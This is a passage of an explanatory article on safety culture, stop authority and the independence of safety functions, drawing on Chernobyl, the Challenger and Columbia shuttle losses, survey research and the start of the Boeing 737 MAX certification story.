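# Safety culture and the independence of safety functions in companies that build automated and AI systems

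## What are a safety function and a safety culture?

Companies that build aircraft, self-driving cars and AI models employ people to judge whether a product is safe enough to use. Suppose an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer has to sign a form stating that a new flight-control computer meets the safety rules, but one test result looks odd. The cause is probably a fault in the test equipment, but finding out would take ten days. The engineer's manager, who will write the engineer's performance review in the spring, needs the signature by Friday because a customer is waiting for the aircraft and the company pays a penalty for every week of delay.

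The manager may well be right about the test equipment, and nobody need be acting in bad faith. But the engineer has good personal reasons to sign on Friday whatever the odd result means. Aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have spent decades developing arrangements to weaken such reasons, and terms to describe those arrangements.

### The basic terms

The engineer belongs to the company's *safety function*, the people whose job is to judge whether a system is safe enough rather than to build or sell it. The safety function includes an engineer who checks a colleague's brake design against the rules, but not the colleague who designed the brakes, however much that colleague cares about safety.

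*Independence* is the degree to which a safety function's reporting line, budget, pay and careers are outside the control of the people whose work it judges. The engineer with the form has little independence, because the person who wants the signature also writes the engineer's performance review. Some engineering standards define levels of independence.

*Stop authority* is the formal power to delay or block a test, a release or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). A test director has stop authority if they can ground a prototype until someone explains a strange reading, rather than only write a memo about it. Stop authority is different from independence. A production manager can have the power to halt the line while reporting to people who want it to keep running. An outside adviser may be independent of the company but unable to stop anything.

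*Certification* is a regulator's formal finding that a design, a product or an organisation meets the legal requirements. For example, a US airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the type.

Regulators rarely have enough staff to check everything themselves, so they use *delegated certification*, in which a company's own employees approve its designs or products on the regulator's behalf. For example, an engineer paid by Boeing may witness a test and accept the result for the FAA. The FAA delegates this work to companies through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and the employees who carry it out are called *unit members*. Boeing had more than 1,000 of them when a panel of experts, selected by the FAA under a 2020 law, examined the company. According to the panel's report, *Organization Designation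 Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, a unit member performing a delegated task is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The engineer therefore represents the government during the task but still has a boss at the company. *Undue pressure* is the usual term for pressure on such an employee to approve something or to keep quiet.

A *safety management system* (SMS) is a company's documented procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. An airline might log every hard landing, change its pilot training in response, and then check whether hard landings become rarer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides an SMS into four parts: policy and objectives, risk management, assurance (the checking) and promotion (training and communication).

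A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of a driverless taxi might argue that its cars are safe enough to carry passengers in one city, in dry weather and below a certain speed, and support each step with test data. The stated use matters because the same data may be worthless as evidence that the cars are safe in snow.

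### Where "safety culture" came from

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test meant to improve safety. The managers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after a power failure could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) recounted that other power stations had refused to run the test because it meant bypassing the reactor's safety systems, but Chernobyl agreed. The operators had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid. In the last half hour before the explosion, they disabled one safety system after another to finish the test, although the reactor's design made it prone to a runaway reaction at low power. A safety committee in Moscow had known of the plan since January and did nothing to stop it.

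The station had safety systems and the country had a safety committee. The problem seemed to be how people regarded them. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), whose experts advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1, its 1986 report on the accident. Two years later, INSAG-3 presented safety culture as a basic principle of management. The term spread quickly, although nobody had defined it precisely.

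INSAG-4, published as the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defines safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG stressed that this covers structures as well as attitudes. By 2016 the IAEA had widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general (ICRPaedia, *Safety culture*, 2019).

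Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, called INSAG's definition of safety culture a "motherhood" statement, meaning that it names an ideal nobody could oppose and gives no means of reaching it. That criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the rest of the document, in which INSAG asked for specific things. Large organisations should have independent internal units that watch over safety and report to senior management. Safety should override production schedules where necessary, and bonuses should not depend on output alone. Individuals should ask themselves a list of questions before any safety-related task, including "What can go wrong?" and "Do I need any assistance?"

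The group also foresaw that companies would respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself. These questions may not have helped much. Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that the definition was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it.

### Reason's five components

Reason argued that a company can build a safety culture out of parts. He named five, and his scheme has become standard in aviation. Each part is easiest to understand as a solution to a problem that another part raises.

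In an *informed culture*, the people who run a system have current knowledge of whatever determines its safety, including the human and organisational factors. In practice, the manager who chairs the release meeting knows which faults are still open and how long they have been open. James Reason thought this was almost the whole of safety culture. Serious accidents are so rare in a well-defended industry that managers can learn almost nothing from their absence, so they have to learn from small errors and near misses.

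Much of that information can come only from the people who made the errors, so an organization needs a *reporting culture*. For example, a technician who fits a part backwards and notices in time fills in a short form before going home, even though nobody else saw the mistake. Reason listed what deters people from reporting: extra work, doubt that management will act, and above all fear of reprisals. He then looked at schemes that had overcome these deterrents. They protect reporters from discipline as far as practicable, keep their names confidential, separate the office that collects reports from the people who hand out punishments, give quick feedback, and make reporting easy.

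NASA, for instance, collects reports from pilots under an agreement with the FAA. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but imposes no fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation on record. NASA received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. At British Airways, which ran its own scheme, the reporting rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and reports of severe and high-risk events fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason took these figures as signs of success. They are encouraging, but without a comparison airline we can't tell whether the reporting caused the fall.

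People will report only if they can predict what will happen to them afterwards, so reporting depends on a *just culture*. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty because colleagues would see reckless people go unpunished. He wanted a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct that everyone understands. To show how hard that line is to draw, he built on cases from the safety consultant David Marx and described three aircraft technicians who all inspect a fuselage at night and miss the same dangerous crack.

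- One wheels out the work stand and the bright lights, as the airline requires, and misses the crack anyway.
- Another walks underneath with a hand-held torch, because it is less trouble.
- The last also uses a torch, but only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-handed and the aircraft is about to leave.

The outcome is the same in every case, so it cannot determine who is to blame. Rule-breaking cannot determine it either, since two of the technicians broke the rules and only the one who was saving effort looks blameworthy. Reason held the company responsible for putting the technician with the broken stand in that position. In a just culture, a supervisor's first question after a mistake is about what the person was trying to do and with what equipment. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the international aviation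 information network GAIN, Reason wrote that organisations that had tried this approach judged only around 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

In a *flexible culture*, control passes to whoever knows the problem best when things speed up, and returns to the normal hierarchy afterwards. If a test starts to go wrong, for example, the junior specialist on the affected subsystem gives the instructions and the director follows them.

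The last element is *learning culture*, the willingness and competence to draw the right conclusions from this information and make real changes. In such a culture, when a third pilot reports misreading the same cockpit label, the company replaces the label instead of sending another reminder to read carefully.

Organisations adapt the scheme, and sometimes weaken it. NASA's *SMA Program Profile* (2014) replaces informed culture with "engaged" culture. Boeing adopted all five of Reason's terms, but the FAA panel found that the company described informed culture mainly as employees completing their training and managers making sure that they could. This differs from what Reason meant, since an engineer can complete every course and still not know which faults are open.

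### The three lines

Reason's components describe how people behave, but not where in the company the safety function should sit. For that, many large firms use a scheme from corporate auditing called the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, published it as a position paper, IIA (2020), which reworked the older "three lines of defense". A new statement replaced the paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

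| Line | Who they are | What they do about the flight-control computer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Those who build and deliver the product | Design it, and manage its risks day to day |
| Second | Specialists in risk, safety or compliance | Advise the designers, monitor their work and challenge it |
| Third | *Internal audit*, a unit that reports to the board | Check whether the company's risk controls exist and work |

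An internal auditor would ask whether the people who judged the computer had enough time and data, and what happened when they refused to sign. The auditor would not normally judge the computer itself.

The 2020 paper gave internal audit strong protection. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and meets the chief auditor without management in the room. Heads of second-line units may also report directly to the board, as the law requires in some financial institutions. But the IIA wrote that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they take part in management's decisions. The paper also allowed one person to hold first-line and second-line duties at once.

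Most safety functions belong in the second line. Auditors are the most independent people inside the company, but they protect that independence by staying out of management decisions, including whether to ship a product, so they should not have the authority to stop a release. If anyone below the board is to have that authority, it has to be someone in management, whose independence will be incomplete. Companies can increase that person's independence, but no organisational structure can make it complete.

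### Belief, procedure and power

INSAG and Reason both use *safety culture* to cover attitudes and structures. This broad definition suits someone trying to run a safe plant, who needs both. It is less helpful for working out why a particular company failed, because what people believe, what the procedures require and who can stop work may conflict. A narrower definition limits *safety culture* to the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats warnings and trades safety against other goals. Procedures then belong to the safety management system, and power falls under independence and stop authority.

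Reason mixed them because, he argued, adults seldom change their values when told to, whereas a company can change its practices, and people who act differently may come to think differently. That may be true, but it works only if people actually follow the new practices. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who advised investigators to look for conflicts between a firm's stated values and its observable behaviour, and then to ask what is driving the behaviour.

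Boeing's reforms after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 show that a company can have good safety procedures on paper that many employees don't understand or trust. The FAA accepted the safety management system (SMS) of Boeing's airliner division in 2020, and an expert panel agreed that the documents reflected the international framework for such systems. But many employees could not explain what the SMS was for, others doubted that it would last, and interviewees distrusted the anonymity of the official reporting channel.

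In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its unit members from the design engineers, and the panel found that this reduced the opportunities for interference. But some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones, despite the "on paper" change. A company supervisor with authority over a unit member's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that person's work for the FAA. The panel concluded that there was still room for *retaliation*, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment for raising a concern.

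The engineer with the form could run into any of these gaps. Suppose the engineer is sure that the odd result matters, and the written procedure forbids signing until someone has explained it. The aircraft will still leave on Friday if the manager can pass the form to a more obliging colleague, and neither better training nor a clearer procedure would prevent that. But even an engineer with an unquestioned power to refuse will probably sign if everybody in the company blames odd readings on the test equipment.

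## Do weak safety cultures cause accidents, and how?

Engineers often investigate the first odd reading properly, find nothing alarming and let it pass. The next one then looks familiar and is easier to dismiss. Researchers have traced this process year by year in the records of several disasters. Those histories are strong evidence that an organisation's habits can contribute to accidents such as the loss of a spacecraft or the capsizing of a ferry. The statistical evidence is weaker. Workplaces that score better on safety culture questionnaires have somewhat fewer accidents on average, but it is unclear how far a good culture prevents accidents and how far having few accidents raises the scores. Some workplaces have also scored well shortly before a serious accident.

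### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. The designers assumed the gas would never reach the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them.

The engineers looked for the cause of the erosion, calculated how deep it could go, and tested damaged rings in the laboratory, where rings with more damage than the flights had produced still sealed. Given these results and the second ring behind the first in each joint, the engineers and their managers judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights came back with eroded rings, the reviewers could compare the damage with what they had already accepted. They now focused mainly on whether it was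 worse than last time, and less on why gas was reaching the rings at all.

In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch up to then, engineers found that hot gas had blown soot past a primary O-ring in a booster. On a flight that April, gas burned through one primary O-ring and damaged the O-ring behind it. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, then imposed a formal launch constraint, which should have kept the shuttle on the ground until somebody resolved the problem. Marshall waived the constraint for every flight that followed.

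The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed this history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a known departure from a design or rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence. A flight produced a sign of danger, the engineers officially acknowledged it, the evidence was reviewed, the managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return was then used as evidence at the next review.

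The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster in 1986, had judged the managers more harshly. It concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol at first did not recognise that the joint was faulty, then did not fix it once they knew, and finally accepted the danger as part of flying, while NASA played down the problem in briefings to senior management. Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed the rules, since the procedures allowed waivers and Marshall filed them. The disagreement affects the remedy, because stricter enforcement would help against managers who break rules but would have done little about an organisation that reached a bad decision by the correct procedure.

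### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the Florida launch site, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA. They recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the previous year's cold flight. They feared a cold O-ring would be too stiff to seal in time.

Four of the engineers later testified that NASA's propulsion experts had attacked their data. NASA officials replied that they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had some reason to doubt that cold was the whole explanation, because soot had also got past a ring on a warm flight, at 75°F. But participants in the teleconference compared only flights with damaged rings. The commission later added the flights without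 damage and found a clear pattern. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that, on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that it was not. Reversing the burden of proof in this way can decide the outcome even when nobody disputes the facts. Neither the engineers nor NASA had enough evidence to prove whether the seal would hold. Normally that uncertainty would stop a launch, but under the reversed rule the launch could go ahead.

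Thiokol's people then left the line to talk among themselves. A senior manager told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers withdrew the recommendation against launching over the engineers' objections. Marshall had said that it would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could in practice stop the launch. But its managers made the decision just after hearing their customer argue against the recommendation. NASA's own safety staff took no part in the call. The commission was surprised to realise that witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning them.

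The warning went no higher than Marshall. The Los Angeles Times reported that Marshall's director, William Lucas, said the "reporting chain" did not require passing Thiokol's concerns to the officials who made the final decision. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that an organisation's divisions, ranks and reporting rules keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody means to hide it. Reviews make this worse because each level shortens what it passes to the next, and a problem marked as resolved at one level may never reach the level above.

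The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the recent history of the O-rings, the advice not to launch below 53°F, or the continuing objections of Thiokol's engineers. The commission thought that if they had known, they would very probably not have launched. That may be too generous, because the Marshall managers knew about the history and the advice and still wanted to launch. Better communication would have helped only if the people above them had not also come to see damaged O-rings as normal.

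Challenger took off the next morning on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. It broke up 73 seconds later at an altitude of 10.4 miles, and all seven people aboard died (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

### What the Columbia investigators found repeated

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing, making a hole in the heat shielding. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

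The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept foam loss much as it had accepted O-ring damage. The original specifications allowed no debris to hit the orbiter, yet foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the same area of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia struck one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying while it studied the problem.

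The burden of proof was again reversed and fell on the engineers who suspected damage. While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers wanted pictures of the wing but could not get managers to support the request. Managers wanted to see a firm need for the pictures, but the engineers could hardly demonstrate serious damage without them. The programme was also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a stage of the International Space Station, and grounding the shuttles over foam would have put that date at risk.

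The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia said that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" (quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*). It traced the organisational causes to years of tight resources, shifting priorities and schedule pressure. It also criticised NASA for coming to regard the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental. Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that the board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The board recommended an independent engineering authority, which NASA later set up in modified form.

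NASA lost the Challenger crew after years of accepting a known departure from the shuttle's design. It reorganised, and seventeen years later it lost the Columbia crew in a similar way. The similarity doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan worked with the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents, but the underlying facts don't depend on her involvement.

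### Drift under pressure

At NASA, people discussed the damage in meetings and approved it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a process that needs no such approval. Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who had started out designing control systems for hazardous plants, compared people at work to gas molecules moving around in a container with three walls. The walls represent the limits beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can manage, or an accident happens.

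Workers constantly vary how they do a job and tend to keep the variations that save effort, while managers encourage the ones that save money. Both pressures push everyday practice away from the limits of workload and budget and towards the limit of safe operation. People can usually feel when money or time is running short, but they may not see the limit of safe operation until somebody crosses it.

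Backup protections can make the limit of safe operation harder to see. If a plant has three independent defences and a worker skips one, nothing happens. The danger of the shortcut depends on whether people in other departments have skipped theirs, which the worker cannot know. Rasmussen therefore expected layered defences to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominated.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the decisions that led to the accident. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. The operator had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one in Calais and the crew had to dock differently, and its managers were pushing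 to save time. People in separate departments were each trying to save money on their own part of the work. Rasmussen thought that if one of them had acted differently, something else would very likely have set off the accident on another day.

This makes some familiar remedies look weaker. Extra safety margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it, and Rasmussen gave anti-lock brakes as an example. Safety culture campaigns encourage safer work, but only while someone keeps them going. Rasmussen preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise working near them.

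Rasmussen's argument is less convincing on the safety function. As regulators moved from detailed rules to general objectives, he expected safety to become one more criterion in ordinary management decisions and the separate safety organisation to become obsolete. But if line managers are under constant pressure to save money, safety staff who are merged into line management will face the same pressure. Rasmussen's own account of drift seems a good reason to keep some of them separate.

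Rasmussen's evidence for drift comes from court reports about the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. But most companies face competition and cut corners somewhere, and nearly all of them avoid a catastrophe in any given year. To know how much drift raises the risk, a researcher would also have to study companies that drifted and had no accident.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

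Researchers have been divided into two groups since the 1980s over how far any culture can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties make a technology dangerous. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a system with *tight coupling*, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both, such as a nuclear power station, will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

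Perrow argued that more safety equipment may not help, because every added device can interact with the rest of the system. He also thought better management could not solve the problem, because complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully provide both. He concluded that society should give up some technologies.

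The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the archives, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident. In one case, a safeguard created the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could check whether the base was still there if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying nuclear weapons, crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken this for a Soviet attack. Sagan also doubted that organisations learn well from such events, because people who fear blame have reasons to hide or reinterpret them.

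Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead how some organisations had very few disasters under conditions that should have produced frequent ones. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found constant training, several people checking the same thing, and authority that moved to whoever knew most when a problem arose, much as in James Reason's flexible culture. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could call off a landing.

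Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, called safety a "dynamic nonevent". The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (2016) explains that a safe day looks as if nothing happened, but people had to make many small adjustments to get that result. In one story from this research, a sailor lost a tool on the deck of a carrier and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land and searched the deck. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

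The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perrow asked whether an accident must eventually happen, while the Berkeley researchers asked why some organisations have so few. La Porte denied ever claiming that good organisation could prevent every accident. But both theories are hard to refute, because a supporter of Perrow can say that a plant with a perfect record has been lucky so far, and a supporter of high reliability theory can say that an organisation that had an accident was never highly reliable.

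Perrow accepted that Challenger was not a good example of an unavoidable accident. A single part with a known defect caused it, and he blamed leaders who had not tried hard enough to be safe. Accidents in which somebody saw the problem and wrote it down may therefore be avoidable, even if some others are not.

### Do surveys of safety culture predict accidents?

Case histories can show how habits contributed to one disaster. To find out whether weak cultures cause accidents in general, researchers have to compare many organisations, which they mostly do with questionnaires. Strictly speaking, these measure *safety climate*, employees' shared impression of how much safety matters to their managers. It gives a snapshot of the culture at one time.

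*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) collected the results of three meta-analyses, by Clarke (2006), Christian and colleagues (2009) and Beus and colleagues (2010), each of which pooled earlier studies. In all three, a better safety climate went with fewer accidents or injuries. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common.

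| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Strength of correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | 6 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues | 11 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Clarke, accidents before the survey | 25 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Clarke, accidents after the survey | 6 | 0.35 | 12% |

These relationships are useful but modest, and the direction of cause is uncertain. People who have just seen a colleague injured may well give their employer a worse score. Beus and colleagues tested for this by separating studies according to whether the injuries or the climate survey came first. They found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Clarke's figures show the opposite pattern, although only six studies in that analysis tracked accidents after the survey. The National Academies' report cites all three meta-analyses as evidence that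 safety culture "consistently influences" behaviour and accidents, which is more than they can establish.

Most of this research also concerns injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts. A company can be good at preventing those and still be badly prepared for an explosion. Barry Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015) that few studies link culture to process safety. An older review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that belief in safety culture was widespread, but that evidence was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

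In the summer of 2010, Morrow and two colleagues, from the NRC and the nuclear industry's own safety institute, surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of the total. They obtained 2,876 usable answers, or about 46 per site, and compared each site's average score with eleven measures of performance for 2010 and 2011. Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.37) and in 2011 (−0.27). The overall score was statistically significantly related to six of the eleven measures in the first year and seven in the second. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 22 tests, so the association is probably real.

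The association is harder to interpret. Some of the measures count faults that inspectors had attributed to safety culture problems, so the study was partly comparing two opinions about culture. Staff at a site that performed badly in spring 2010 may also have given it low scores that summer as a result. The 2011 figures only partly address this, because a plant's problems may persist from one year to the next and the analysis did not adjust for earlier performance. Morrow and colleagues wrote that a single survey could not establish cause. They also found no significant relationship between the survey scores and the rate of ordinary workplace accidents, the outcome most earlier research had relied on.

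Employees at almost every site strongly agreed that safety was their personal responsibility, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and these answers revealed very little about how the plant performed. Answers about whether colleagues promptly identified and reported problems were more useful, because sites with low scores had more safety complaints to the regulator in both years. Employees may go to the regulator when they doubt that their company will act.

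Studies that follow the same people over time are rarer. Neal and Griffin (2006) surveyed staff at an Australian hospital over five years. According to Morrow and colleagues, a better safety climate predicted more motivation to work safely, which predicted safer behaviour. Safer behaviour in turn predicted fewer accidents the following year. Climate did not predict accidents directly. This fits the idea that culture affects accidents through people's behaviour, but the effect is weaker at each step.

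### Two good surveys and the accidents that followed

In 2003 researchers surveyed the safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore oil and gas platform. On 28 November 2004 the crew lost control of a well. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reports that workers had pulled out a length of casing, which sucked gas from the reservoir into the well, and that the gas escaped through a worn outer casing to the sea floor. The gas did not ignite and nobody was hurt, but the regulator called the leak one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf, according to TerraDaily (2005). The operator was fined about 10 million euros.

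After the Snorre A blowout, the operator, Statoil (now Equinor), found weaknesses in its organisation, management, systems and work processes (*Snorre A blowout causes analysed*, 2005). In *Assessing safety culture*, Stian Antonsen compared a 2003 safety culture survey, which had given a favourable picture, with the reports of two investigations of the blowout. According to Strauch's summary, workers had believed that people followed procedures and reported incidents far more than they actually did. Antonsen concluded that the survey would have been of little use for predicting the blowout.

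A Dutch study found a similar mismatch. In September 2013 a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force completed a safety culture assessment, and a few weeks later one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) compared the assessment with the accident report in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*. The 31 of the squadron's 76 members who answered the assessment had described a unit that spoke openly, learned from mistakes and balanced the mission against safety. The accident investigators found that the co-pilot had seen the light post and not mentioned it, that the crew had turned without the required clearance, and that a similar accident had happened three years earlier.

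One accident is too little evidence for the title's claim that good scores predict bad outcomes. The researchers also had to use their own judgment to score each statement in the accident report on a scale from "pathological" to "generative". One finding they rated as pathological included the remark that human attention is limited, which is true in any culture. The accident report scored better than the survey on one topic, how free employees felt to act on safety concerns.

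In both studies, the researchers looked at a workplace that had had accidents, one a platform and the other a squadron, so they could not say how many others scored well and had none. Their results are compatible with the correlations in the larger studies, which leave most of the variation in accidents unexplained. But they are a warning to any company that surveys only its own staff. The average score across the American nuclear sites was 5.61 out of 7, so a company should expect a favourable result whether or not it has a serious problem. Steijn (2024), reviewing the research for a Dutch journal of occupational health, concluded that researchers had yet to settle whether culture and performance are related at all. That is a little too pessimistic, since the larger studies did find correlations, but whether those correlations are causal is still largely unsettled.

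### Hindsight and the "poor culture" label

Investigators know how events turned out, which makes it hard for them to judge what people should have seen beforehand. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave readers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended, giving different readers different endings. They tended to rate the ending they were given as having been likely all along, and did not notice that knowing it had influenced them. This is called *hindsight bias*. Before Challenger launched in January 1986, the O-ring memos were a few among many documents about many parts, most of which worked, though the memos look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

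Broken rules mislead investigators in a similar way. Rasmussen observed that people at work almost never follow instructions exactly, because whoever wrote them could not foresee every situation. Civil servants who want to strike without stopping work do so by following every rule. So an investigator who looks for a violation after an accident will nearly always find one, and would probably have found one on a day when nothing went wrong.

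The blowout on the Snorre A platform shows that a broken rule may be weak evidence of a poor safety culture. Most of the crew left by helicopter, and about 35 people stayed to regain control of the well. According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), those who stayed saved the platform by breaking several safety regulations to restore main power and pump in drilling mud. An investigator who counted only broken rules would have faulted the rescue as well as the mistakes that made it necessary.

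"Poor safety culture" is an especially easy explanation for an accident because the term can cover almost anything. Investigators have cited it after the Texas City refinery explosion, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, among others. They may have been right each time, but they seldom examine companies that have had no accident, where they might find the same shortcuts and frightened junior staff. If the accident is the only evidence of a poor culture, the explanation is circular.

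Blaming an accident on "poor culture" can also do harm. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of the Norwegian petroleum industry, suggested that investigators who do this may stop looking for causes too early. When investigation reports used "poor culture" to mean that workers had broken many rules, companies may have responded mainly by enforcing the rules more strictly, without asking why workers had found them impractical.

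Strauch recommends that investigators first identify particular company decisions, such as cutting training or ignoring a report, and show step by step how each contributed to the accident. They should draw conclusions about the culture only afterward, from those decisions. For Challenger, they would ask who waived the launch constraint on flight after flight, what evidence those people had, and who could have refused without risking a contract or a career.

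## How did the 737 MAX pass certification with a dangerous flight-control system?

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered an automatic system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

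The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, but the FAA officials responsible for approving it did not know. By then the FAA had handed most of the checking to Boeing employees. Some of them noticed the weaknesses that later caused the crashes, but no rule required them to tell the FAA.

The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff use harsher language than other investigators, but they had about 600,000 pages of records to work from, and the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails.

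### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a competitor from scratch, so it put bigger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The previous model's engines were only 17 inches off the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls. FAA rules require the control column to resist the pilot's pull smoothly as the angle increases. In one test manoeuvre, a high-speed turn, the MAX's column went slack instead. Boeing tried attaching small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

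So Boeing turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. The original version addressed a handling problem in a manoeuvre that airline pilots hardly ever fly. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, described this version as "relatively benign".

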